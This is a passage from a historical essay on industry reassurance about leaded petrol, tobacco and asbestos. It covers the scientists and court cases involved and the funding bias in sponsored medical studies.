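Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an apparent "gift of God", and the makers said that nothing else could prevent engine knock. Kovarik shows that they knew this was false. Ethyl alcohol blended into petrol also prevented knock, and Midgley had described such alternatives in a 1922 paper. The false claim mattered because the benefit of a risky product is only what it adds to the next best option. If a safe plant could have given the town $95 million of the chemical plant's $100 million benefit, the chemical plant would have added only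 $5 million, and the town's risk threshold would have fallen from 1% to about 0.05%.

Some of the most useful opinions never reached the public. Days before the conference, Frederick Flinn, a Columbia researcher who had studied the additive for Ethyl, wrote to a government official that he was "convinced that there is some hazard" and asked him to keep this confidential. Emery Hayhurst, a respected Ohio health official, argued at the conference that any poisonings should have been noticed during 27 months of sales. In private he agreed that lead did not belong in the human body, but feared that restricting it on those grounds would halt progress. Most people didn't know that Hayhurst was also a consultant to Ethyl. He therefore reassured the public without disclosing his interest or his judgement that the risk was worth taking. Flinn's letter would have been strong evidence if he had published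 it, since it went against the interest of the company that paid for his work.

### The study of 252 men

The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of experts and to pay for its investigation entirely from public funds. With only seven months to work, the committee examined 252 men: 134 drivers or garage workers who used leaded petrol, 57 men who did similar jobs with unleaded petrol, and 61 who worked in factories with heavy lead dust. Kovarik reports that the researchers found some damage to red blood cells in the men exposed to leaded petrol, but no obvious signs of poisoning. In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's sale and use.

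A study of this size could easily miss a serious danger. If leaded petrol had made one in a hundred users seriously ill during the study, the chance of seeing no cases among 134 men would still have been about 26%. At one in a thousand, the chance would have been 87%, though that rate would mean 100,000 sick people in a population of 100 million. The drivers had used leaded petrol for only about two years, and the study included no children.

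In its report, the committee warned that longer use might lead to chronic disease, and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research. The Public Health Service never did the follow-up, and instead accepted a proposal that the industry pay for further studies. Newspapers widely reported that leaded petrol had been found safe, though a careful reader of the report in 1926 would have concluded only that the fuel didn't quickly poison healthy men.

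### Kehoe's rule

The proposal to let industry pay came from Robert Kehoe, a physician whom GM had hired in 1924 to investigate hazards in its plants. At the conference he promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, the companies would stop distributing leaded petrol "from that moment". But he said nobody should throw away so useful a product on the basis of opinion. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how this demand for proof became the industry's main defence for about forty years. Kehoe's full case had three premises: lead in the body is natural, it does no harm below a certain threshold, and critics must show harm before anyone restricts it.

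Kehoe said lead was natural because he found it even in people he took to be unexposed. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, explains that these people had been exposed. The first group worked at GM's Dayton plant, where they didn't handle the additive but worked around it. When critics objected, Kehoe tested villagers in rural Mexico and found lead in them too, but they cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. A study in which everyone has absorbed lead can't show what people would be like without it.

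To find the threshold, Kehoe's laboratory had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead, sometimes for years. It settled on 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults, the level at which a doctor could notice symptoms. Kehoe also found that people excreted about as much lead as they took in, which suggested that the body could cope with it. But this research couldn't rule out harm that produced no obvious symptoms, such as a child's loss of a few IQ points.

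It is partly reasonable to demand that critics show harm. Nobody can prove that a substance is absolutely safe, as a defender of leaded petrol pointed out in 1975, and a society that banned everything anyone feared would lose a great deal. Henderson wanted the opposite rule, under which nobody could sell a substance like leaded petrol until someone had proved it harmless, and some later laws came closer to his view. But Kehoe's version let Ethyl go on selling the fuel, whether or not it was harmful, until someone proved that it was.

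For decades hardly anyone was in a position to try to prove harm. The lead industry built Kehoe's laboratory, financed most of his research and paid nearly all of his salary. From 1925 to 1958 he was also Ethyl's medical director. In 1966 he told the Senate that the makers and distributors of lead additives had paid for most of the research on lead in the general population.

By then Kehoe could point to more than forty years without proof of harm to the public. Suppose, with invented figures, that well-funded independent researchers would have had a 90% chance of finding the harm if it existed. If they found nothing, that would favour safety by 10 to 1. If researchers who depended on the industry and looked mainly for obvious poisoning had only a 10% chance, finding nothing would favour safety by about 1.1 to 1. Kehoe may have been entirely sincere, but the lack of contrary data mostly reflected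 who was doing the research and what they were looking for.

### Patterson's clean laboratory

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), showed that the lead wasn't natural. He had been trying to work out the age of the Earth by measuring tiny amounts of lead in rocks, but lead from the air, his equipment and even his hair kept contaminating the samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, and realised that other scientists had been mistaking such contamination for natural background lead.

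In 1965 Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people would in an uncontaminated world. Caltech's *Lead* gives his figures for how much a person absorbed each day:

| Source | Natural environment (micrograms) | United States in 1965 (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| City air | 0.004 | 10 |
| Thirty cigarettes | – | 10 |

Patterson's figures for natural lead levels were open to challenge because he had inferred them from chemistry, partly by comparing lead with similar metals. But he also had evidence of where the modern lead came from. Lead has several isotopes, or atoms of different weights, and their proportions vary with the source. Lead from Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow on a remote mountain had the same proportions, while lead in prehistoric sediment from the nearby ocean floor did not. Measurements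 of Greenland ice and ancient mummies later supported his conclusion. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives an estimate of 0.016 micrograms per decilitre for pre-industrial blood, less than a thousandth of the American average he reported in 1965.

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication and called him "woefully ignorant", but recommended printing it so that readers could see its faults. Patterson later said that visitors from Ethyl had offered him research money in the hope of favourable results. After he refused, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. His measurements overturned the claim that typical lead levels were natural, but they didn't yet show that those levels made anyone ill.

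Kehoe and Patterson both testified at Senate hearings on air pollution in June 1966. The chairman, Edmund Muskie, asked Kehoe whether, leaving costs aside, it would be better for health to replace lead with a non-toxic additive that worked equally well. The U.S. Senate's *Air Pollution Abatement* (1966) shows Kehoe hesitating over several exchanges. He said that "we must investigate every material that we introduce into our environment" because it might have unknown effects. Henderson had asked for much the same thing in 1925. Kehoe was demanding evidence that lead's substitutes were safe, although he required lead's critics to prove that it was harmful. When Muskie pressed him, he agreed that he would gladly exchange any risk for certain safety.

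Patterson told the senators that the body's response to a poison changes gradually as the dose rises, so there was no reason to expect harm to begin only when a doctor could see it. He suspected that ordinary levels of lead were damaging people's nervous systems, but testing this required a different kind of study.

### What children's teeth showed

Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist who later wrote the history of Kehoe and Patterson quoted above, ran that study with several colleagues. Teeth record past lead exposure better than blood does, so they collected teeth from more than 2,000 young schoolchildren. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979) compared 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. The high-lead children did worse on an IQ test and on measures of attention and speech processing. None of 39 other variables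 the researchers examined could explain these differences.

The study couldn't prove that lead was the cause, because some unmeasured difference between the families might have been responsible. It also compared children near the two extremes, so it was better suited to detecting an effect than to measuring how much an average child had lost. But *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* describes a 1990 analysis that combined twelve later studies and found strong evidence of harm at lead levels far below the official level of concern in the 1970s. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* reports that studies in several countries found no sign of a safe threshold. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and a law firm representing Ethyl prompted a second investigation in 1991, but both investigations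 cleared him.

The United States had started removing lead from petrol before Needleman published, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to fit to reduce other pollutants. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol gradually. Ethyl sued and won, but a larger panel of judges reversed the decision in 1976, ruling that the agency could act as a precaution without first proving actual harm. Average blood lead in American children fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the mid-1990s.

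The United States banned the last leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and most of Europe followed in 2000. In 2002, 117 countries still used it, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a press release from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Sub-Saharan Africa stopped in 2006, and Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021, almost a century after Clark's warning. UNEP cites an estimate that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

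*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that childhood lead exposure took 824 million IQ points from Americans alive in 2015, an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, at 5.9 points each. The exact figure is uncertain because no national blood surveys existed before 1976, so earlier exposure had to be inferred from petrol sales, and the total includes some lead from paint and pipes. Few parents or doctors could notice a loss of two or three points in any one child, so waiting for visible cases would probably never have revealed the harm.

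## What tobacco and asbestos companies knew and said

Kehoe may have believed everything he said about lead. The tobacco and asbestos companies are easier to judge because lawsuits forced them to hand over internal documents. Anyone can now compare what their officials told the public with what they told one another in the same years.

When a company wrongly calls its product safe, its officials may have made a sincere error, following the evidence honestly but reaching the wrong conclusion. They may hold a motivated belief, accepting the claim because it suits them and looking for flaws in unwelcome studies that they would never look for in welcome ones. They may publish selectively, releasing some true results and holding back others. Or they may be lying, saying things they believe to be false. A reassurance that the company would have offered anyway is weak evidence in all four cases,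 but the difference matters a great deal to a listener deciding whether to trust the company's data and promises.

### The first evidence against cigarettes

Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Much stronger evidence came in 1950 from case-control studies, in which researchers compare the past habits of people with a disease with those of similar people without it. In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill questioned 649 men with lung cancer and 649 male patients without it. Two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. The odds of lung cancer were therefore about 14 times as high for smokers as for non-smokers.

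Ernst Wynder, a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a well-known chest surgeon, published a similar American study the same year. Graham smoked heavily and had doubted that smoking caused lung cancer, joking that sales of nylon stockings had risen too. He changed his mind when he saw the results, and later gave up smoking. He died of lung cancer in 1957. His early doubts look sincere, since he helped collect the evidence that could prove him wrong and then accepted it.

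In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger painted tar from cigarette smoke onto the backs of mice, and 44% of the mice developed skin cancer. Earlier that year Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds, had reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between long, heavy smoking and lung cancer.

On December 15, 1953, the heads of the leading American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They planned a joint research committee and a national advertisement with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, as PBS's *A Council of War* describes. They also agreed not to compete on safety. No company would claim its brand was less likely to cause "you-know-what", according to a planning memo quoted in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), a D.C. Circuit appeal ruling in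 the later fraud case.

Tobacco companies published an advertisement titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" on January 4, 1954. It ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million people (Abdalla and Abdalla, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, 2021). The companies said there was no proof that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and that they believed their products were not injurious to health. They promised to treat people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

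The claim that nobody had proved the link was defensible in January 1954. Case-control studies can mislead if patients misremember their habits or if the comparison group is unusual, and results from the skin of mice may not apply to human lungs. In Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies argued that their pledges weren't false at the time. Teague's review shows that one company's chemist took the danger seriously, but it doesn't show what every chief executive believed. So we can't tell from the Frank Statement alone whether the executives were lying or had persuaded themselves that what they said was true.

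Hill & Knowlton's founder, John Hill, had persuaded the executives that they would do better to fund science than to shun it. By 1986 the research committee, since renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, could boast of spending more than $130 million on research that had led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Yet most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, the people who chose the projects were usually lawyers, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They did fund research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

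Much of this research was sound, and many of the scientists had no reason to feel compromised. But most of the 2,600 papers didn't examine whether smoking causes disease, so they provide almost no evidence on that question. Their number was still useful in court. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of every university and medical school that had received the council's grants.

### Fisher's common cause

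The tobacco industry's most formidable ally was R. A. Fisher, who had invented much of modern statistics, including the theory of the randomised experiment. In letters to the *British Medical Journal* and *Nature* in 1957 and 1958, he argued that smoking might not be the cause of the extra lung cancers. He was a pipe smoker and a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers. These were good reasons to give his opinion alone little weight, but his critics still had to answer his argument.

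Two things can occur together because a third causes both, as age causes both grey hair and a higher death rate. Fisher suggested that certain genes might similarly make people both keener to smoke and more prone to lung cancer. He cited a German study of twins in which about a quarter of the identical pairs differed clearly in their smoking habits, compared with about half of the fraternal pairs, who share fewer genes. He also argued that if smoke caused the cancer, inhaling it should increase the risk, yet in Doll and Hill's data 62% of the men with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67% of the others.

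In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues worked out how strong a common cause would have to be. Suppose smoking does nothing, and a gene multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by $k$. If a share $p_1$ of smokers and a smaller share $p_0$ of non-smokers carry the gene, smokers will get lung cancer more often than non-smokers by a factor of

$$R=\frac{1+p_1(k-1)}{1+p_0(k-1)}$$

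Suppose half of smokers and a tenth of non-smokers carry the gene, so it is five times as common among smokers. If it multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 20, smokers will have 3.6 times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers. If it multiplies the risk by 1,000, they will have 4.96 times the rate. However much the gene raises the risk, the ratio between the two rates can never reach five. In general, $R$ is smaller than $p_1/p_0$.

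Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so any gene that explained the difference would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 90% of smokers carried it, fewer than 10% of non-smokers could. People who smoked more than two packs a day had about 60 times the risk, so even if all of them carried the gene, fewer than one in 60 non-smokers could. Cornfield and his colleagues noted that, despite a diligent search, nobody had found any characteristic that differed so much between the groups. The twin data suggested that genes had some influence on smoking, but far less than this explanation required.

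They also replied that lung cancer had become far more common within a few decades, while a population's genes don't change that fast, and that people who gave up smoking had lower rates than those who carried on. Fisher could have answered that the gene also made it harder to quit, but he would have needed a new coincidence to explain each new fact. His point about inhaling was a fair puzzle at the time, but later studies that followed large groups of smokers found more lung cancer among those who inhaled.

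Fisher's common cause does exist, but its effect is small. In 2008 geneticists found variants in the genes for nicotine receptors that are associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer. Each copy raises the odds of lung cancer by about 30%, far too little to explain a ninefold difference, and at least part of that increase comes from carriers smoking more.

Wynder was one of Cornfield's co-authors and had his reputation at stake, but anyone can check the algebra. Fisher died in 1962 without changing his mind. Motivated belief seems the most likely explanation. He emphasized one awkward result about inhaling and gave little weight to the opposing evidence, but he argued in public, with published data, and nothing suggests that he privately thought cigarettes were deadly.

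The tobacco companies had less excuse than Fisher. In 1958, three scientists from the British tobacco industry visited laboratories and institutions in the United States and Canada, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. The industry could still quote Fisher's doubts, but its own scientists had told it that few experts shared them.

### Forty years of an open question

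The American tobacco companies said for more than forty years that the link between smoking and disease was unproven. The table below compares some of their private and public statements. Most of the examples come from evidence the D.C. Circuit reviewed, and the 1964 denial comes from Expose Tobacco's *Decades of Lies Show the Tobacco Industry Can’t Be Trusted*.

| Years | In private | In public |
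|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Philip Morris's head of research sees little basis for disputing the Surgeon General's report on smoking | Philip Morris doesn't accept "that there are harmful agents in tobacco" |
| 1969–71 | The same man informs the company's president about the danger of smoking in pregnancy | The president denies on television that cigarettes endanger pregnant women or their babies |
| 1978 | A British American Tobacco memo says that most smokers who switch to a weaker brand take in more smoke to get the same nicotine | Companies promote "light" cigarettes as less harmful |
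| 1980–81 | A Philip Morris scientist finds "little to criticize" in a paper showing that secondhand smoke damages the airways | The industry's trade body attacks a study linking secondhand smoke to disease |
| 1991–94 | A Reynolds report says the company is "basically in the nicotine business" | Reynolds's chief executive swears to Congress that he believes nicotine is not addictive |

In 1969 an internal memo at Brown & Williamson, an American subsidiary of British American Tobacco, stated the strategy explicitly: "Doubt is our product." Its author saw doubt as the best way to compete with the body of fact in the public's mind. A company can profit from doubt without winning the argument, because a smoker who thinks the experts disagree has a reason to put off quitting. At about the same time, the public relations chief of the industry's trade body, the Tobacco Institute, warned its president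 that a court might find them guilty of making "false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

Light cigarettes did particular harm because people worried about their health bought them instead of quitting. Companies advertised low tar and nicotine levels, as measured by a machine. Smokers inhaled more than these measurements indicated because they took deeper and more frequent puffs or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, mostly without noticing. For some time, the companies understood this better than public health officials did, but they kept it quiet and internally called the products "health reassurance" brands.

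On April 14, 1994, the chief executives of seven tobacco companies swore before a House subcommittee that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Brown & Williamson's general counsel had written in 1963 that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. WHO (2019) lists the testimony among the industry's lies. But the executives had sworn only to what they believed, which is very hard to disprove. The Justice Department investigated them for perjury but never charged them.

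Within weeks, thousands of pages that a paralegal had copied from Brown & Williamson's files reached newspapers and a professor in California. Researchers published the first studies of the industry's documents in 1995, as *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* recounts. In 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states and agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. They also had to open their litigation files to the public and, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, close the Council for Tobacco Research and two sister organisations. Some documents stayed secret, mainly because the companies said they concerned legal advice or trade secrets.

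### How a court decided that they knew

The federal government had to prove more than the states' settlement required, because it accused the tobacco companies of fraud. Fraud requires intent, so an honest mistake doesn't count. The nine-month trial included evidence from well over 200 witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for fifty years (California Healthline, *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*).

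The companies appealed, arguing in part that Kessler had inferred corporate intent by combining what different employees knew. The objection has some force. If a toxicologist knows that a product causes cancer and a press officer, unaware of this, denies it, the company has made a false statement even though no employee has lied. The appeal judges also doubted this approach, and instead considered the state of mind of the officials who made or approved each statement.

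The judges still upheld the finding of fraud. There is rarely direct evidence of someone's state of mind, so they accepted an inference: the company's research showed that smoking was harmful or addictive, internal memos repeatedly accepted the result, and then a senior executive publicly denied it. It was conceivable that one head of research didn't know the company's main findings, but not that dozens of such people over several decades didn't. William Farone, who worked at Philip Morris for 18 years, testified that he never met a scientist there who said smoking didn't cause disease. When he talked to executives about the evidence, they discussed how to respond to it and didn't dispute it.

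The judges added that the executives had at least shown reckless disregard for the truth, which is enough for fraud. An executive who avoids reading the research so that he can keep denying the danger with a clear conscience may not be lying in the ordinary sense, but the law can still treat his denials as fraud.

Secondhand smoke was harder to judge, because the court accepted that scientists reached no consensus on it until 1986. The companies said their statements were honest opinions about an unsettled matter. The judges rejected this defence because the companies' own research had pointed to the danger since the 1970s. An outsider in 1982 could not have caught the lie by comparing the denials with the published science. The companies also set up a seemingly independent research centre on the subject. Reviewers with tobacco ties were far more likely than others to conclude that passive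 smoking was harmless.

Kessler found no proof of the government's allegation that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for a safer cigarette. She couldn't make them give up their past profits, because the appeal court had ruled out that remedy during the trial. But she banned words such as "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. The appeal court largely upheld her ruling in 2009, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010 (*Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*). The corrections began to appear in newspapers in November 2017, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

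### The asbestos companies' silence

From 1952 to 1956 the tobacco company Lorillard sold Kent cigarettes with a new filter that contained asbestos, and advertised the filter as the greatest health protection in cigarette history.

Asbestos fibres resist heat, so builders and shipyards used the mineral for insulation, and manufacturers put it in brakes and roofing. In 1930 two British officials, E. R. A. Merewether and C. W. Price, reported on 363 workers at asbestos textile factories. They found scarring of the lungs, called asbestosis, in 95 of them, including about four in five of those who had worked there for at least twenty years. They examined only current workers, so the figures left out anyone who had become too ill to continue. In 1931 Britain introduced rules to control the dust.

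In 1935 the editor of *Asbestos*, a trade magazine, asked Sumner Simpson, the president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, whether it could print something about asbestosis. At the companies' request, the magazine had published nothing on the disease. Simpson wrote to Vandiver Brown, the chief lawyer of Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that minimizing publicity about the disease would best serve their interests. Neither man questioned whether the disease was real. Lawyers for sick workers obtained the letters in the 1970s.

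Silence takes less effort than the tobacco companies' denials, and it is harder to punish because there is no false statement to quote. It works best when few other people have the information, so the asbestos companies also tried to control research. In 1936 a group of them began paying for experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. Under their agreement, the companies owned the results and would decide whether and how to make them public.

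Leroy Gardner, who ran the laboratory, reported privately in 1943 that most of a group of eleven mice had developed lung tumours after breathing asbestos dust. He thought the result was inconclusive because the group was so small and the mice may have come from a strain prone to tumours. An honest sponsor could have shared his caution and paid for a better experiment. Gardner died in 1946, and in 1948 the companies decided that the report must not mention cancer. The version that the laboratory's scientists published in 1951 discussed asbestosis but left out the tumours, so a doctor who read it would not have learned of the most serious danger the experiments had suggested.

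In 1949 Kenneth Smith, a company doctor at Johns-Manville's Canadian mine, wrote about men whose X-rays showed early asbestosis but who didn't yet feel ill. He advised that such a man "should not be told of his condition", so that he could live and work in peace and the company could benefit from his experience. These men bore nearly all of the downside, and might have changed jobs if they had known what their employer knew about their lungs.

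### The cancer studies

Scientists whom the companies didn't control established the link with cancer. In 1955 Doll, already well known for his work on smoking, published a study of 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in the dusty parts of a British asbestos factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with the 0.8 expected from national death rates. If asbestos made no difference, the chance of eleven or more deaths would be about one in a billion. The factory's owners had tried to stop him from publishing.

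Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, is so rare without asbestos exposure that even a small cluster is striking. In 1960 Christopher Wagner and two colleagues described 33 cases from South Africa. All but one of the patients had probably been exposed to asbestos, but many had never worked with it, and some had only lived near the mines as children. After this, a company could no longer treat asbestos as a danger only to factory workers.

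Irving Selikoff, a doctor in New York, studied men who installed asbestos insulation. He couldn't rely on the manufacturers for records, so he used the membership rolls of the insulators' union. Of 632 men, 45 had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, when he would have expected between six and seven. He published the results in 1964 and led a conference on asbestos at the New York Academy of Sciences that year. *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* calls the conference course-changing. Johns-Manville began to put warnings on some of its products in 1964, but warned only that breathing excessive amounts of asbestos over long periods might be harmful.

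The US government was slow as well. In April 1978 the Surgeon General sent an advisory about asbestos to all 400,000 American physicians. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* describes this as the first systematic government effort to warn them, 48 years after the British factory report.

### What the victims could recover

In 1973, a federal appeals court ruled in a lawsuit by Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, that a manufacturer must test its product and know as much about it as an expert would. A company could no longer defend itself by saying it had never looked for hazards. The ruling opened the way for thousands of other workers to sue, and the 1935 letters helped persuade juries that the companies had known of the danger.

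On August 26, 1982, Johns-Manville's parent company filed for bankruptcy. The company was still profitable and had a net worth of more than $1 billion, but it faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected many more. The filing immediately halted the lawsuits. A trust to pay the victims opened in 1988 and ran short of money within about two years. From 1995 it paid 10% of the agreed value of each claim, and in 2001 it cut the rate to 5%.

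Manville was one of America's largest industrial companies, so few people in 1935 would have thought it too poor to pay for the harm it did. But asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear. By the time the bills came, the executives who had preferred silence had long since collected their salaries and left, and shareholders who had sold in time kept their gains.

### Asbestos today

The United States didn't ban the last uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos it still imported, until 2024. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, but a court struck down most of that rule in 1991. According to EPA's *Biden-Harris Administration finalizes ban on ongoing uses of asbestos* (2024), the new rule immediately banned imports for the chlorine industry and gave eight chlorine plants between five and twelve years to replace their asbestos equipment.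 It banned asbestos car brakes after six months and most asbestos gaskets after two years, though one nuclear site may use its gaskets until the end of 2037.

The ban is still in force. EPA considered revising it in 2025 but gave up that July. On November 19, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out every challenge to the rule, from chemical companies that thought it went too far and from a union and health groups that thought it didn't go far enough. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Engelhardt (2026) explains that none of the challengers had shown standing, meaning a definite injury that gave them the right to sue. The court therefore didn't decide whether the ban was lawful.

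Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, points out that the asbestos ban does nothing about the asbestos already in older buildings. One of the groups that sued represented firefighters, who develop mesothelioma at twice the rate of the general population, but the court considered their claim of increased risk too vague. So people at risk of a disease that develops slowly may be unable to challenge a weak rule until they are ill.

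Asbestos at work caused about 230,700 deaths worldwide in 2023, according to a modelled estimate in *Burden of cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure in the Americas, 1990–2023* (Girardi, Brauer and colleagues, 2026). The model works backwards from mesothelioma deaths to estimate how many people were exposed. The EPA links more than 40,000 American deaths a year to asbestos. Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil still mine asbestos, and an industry group, the International Chrysotile Association, maintains that chrysotile is safe if people follow the proper procedures, Chemistry World reports.

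Companies facing lawsuits still pay for research. *The Case for a Global Ban on Asbestos* explains how this can distort the literature without anyone faking a result. Once scientists agree that a substance is dangerous, public funders see no point in proving it again, so most of the new money comes from people who would gain from doubt. A reviewer who only counts recent papers may then think that opinion has shifted. A journal's *Corrigendum* (2012) added a statement about the building products company Georgia-Pacific to the declarations of interest in four papers on chrysotile asbestos, published between 2008 and 2011. The company had once sold joint compound containing chrysotile and was defending lawsuits over it. The papers' first readers hadn't seen the full declaration.

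### What outsiders could see at the time

A smoker in 1960 or an insulator in 1950 had no access to the private papers that now make these companies' behaviour look obvious. Some signs were visible from outside, but they revealed some behaviours more clearly than others.

| Behaviour | Clearest example | What an outsider could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | Graham before his own study | He collected evidence that could prove him wrong, and changed his mind |
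| Motivated belief | Fisher, probably | He accepted weak evidence on one side and demanded much more on the other |
| Selective publication | The Saranac report of 1951 | Very little, unless someone revealed who controlled the results |
| Lying | Tobacco executives on smoking and disease | A position that never moved, though motivated belief can look the same |

The most useful sign was whether the speaker's position changed as evidence came in. In 1954 the tobacco companies said it was an open question whether smoking caused lung cancer, and it arguably was. They said the same after the US Surgeon General named smoking as a cause in 1957, after Cornfield's reply to Fisher in 1959, and after the Surgeon General's full report in 1964. By then a listener could reasonably conclude that the companies would say this whatever the evidence showed, and so could ignore the claim. A stubborn but honest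 sceptic might have done the same as the companies, so this sign couldn't prove that anyone was lying.

The tobacco companies' 1954 Frank Statement promised cooperation and more research, but it named no finding that would lead the companies to admit the danger or stop selling cigarettes. Asking them to name one would have helped. Someone who sincerely thinks the evidence is too weak can usually describe stronger evidence that would convince them. If they reject that evidence when it arrives, they show that their original objection wasn't the real one.

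The conduct of people outside the companies was also informative. In 1918 a US government report by Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential insurance company, noted that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers because they assumed the work was unhealthy. Hoffman had no proof that asbestos killed people, but the insurers would have lost money by ignoring the danger, whereas the manufacturers had a financial reason not to admit it. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* reports that American doctors, many of whom had smoked, quit in large numbers over the decades it covers. They could read the studies, and their own health was at stake. Among the general public, cigarette consumption fell by 6% in 1954 and then rose again.

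The companies themselves confessed much less often. In the late 1990s Liggett, a small maker of discount cigarettes, admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and cooperated with the governments suing its rivals. The admission helped Liggett settle lawsuits it could hardly afford to fight, so it was less of a sacrifice than it seemed. It also came more than thirty years too late for scientists to learn anything new about cigarettes from it, but it made the other companies' professed uncertainty harder to believe.

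By 1959, a careful outsider could have known that cigarettes caused lung cancer without knowing whether the companies were lying, because millions of people smoked, hospitals recorded what they died of, and independent researchers could compare the two. Asbestos workers could learn less about their risk because the companies held the X-rays, the employment records and the Saranac Laboratory's results. Selikoff could count the insulators' deaths only because their union had kept a list of its members.

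## How often interested parties have been wrong, and how often alarms have been false

Historians study lead, tobacco and asbestos because they ended badly, so these cases can show how false reassurance works but not how common it is. Suppose manufacturers vouch for 1,000 products and are wrong about 20. A historian who picks the three worst disasters will find that the makers were wrong every time. The historian would find the same if the makers had been wrong about 500 products, so the three disasters can't be used to estimate how often manufacturers are wrong.

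The European Environment Agency ran into this selection problem with *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a volume of case studies that all involved governments ignoring warnings about a real hazard. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the agency's second volume (2013), reports that the editors had asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake but received none they thought suitable. Collections of false alarms are selective in the other direction. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* covers only scares judged unfounded or exaggerated.

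Measuring an error rate requires a list of claims chosen without regard to how they turned out. Medical researchers have come closest to this, because they can sort thousands of published studies by who funded them.

### How far sponsored studies favour the sponsor

The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than other studies do. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, measured it for drugs and medical devices in 2017. Its review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, draws on 75 papers that each compared sponsored studies with others. The ratios below show how much more often sponsored studies had each feature, and the ranges show how far each ratio might be off through chance.

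| Feature of the study | Ratio, sponsored to other | Likely range | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Reaches a favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Reports favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Reaches a conclusion that matches its results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Hides from participants who got which treatment | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

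If 50 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies did. The figure for harms matters most for judging reassurance about safety, but it is the least certain. The reviewers had only four papers on harms, rated the evidence as very low quality, and found no clear difference between sponsored and independent studies. Sponsored studies might report favourable results on harms less often than independent ones, or nearly three times as often.

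Standard checks of study quality don't explain the effect. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (hiding who gets which treatment). A doctor who followed Drazen's advice to judge each trial by its report would have rated the sponsored ones slightly higher and missed the effect.

The Cochrane reviewers had interests too. They had written some of the papers they were reviewing, and one had been an expert witness for people trying to sue over testosterone supplements. But an economist using a different method has since found a similar bias, as described below.

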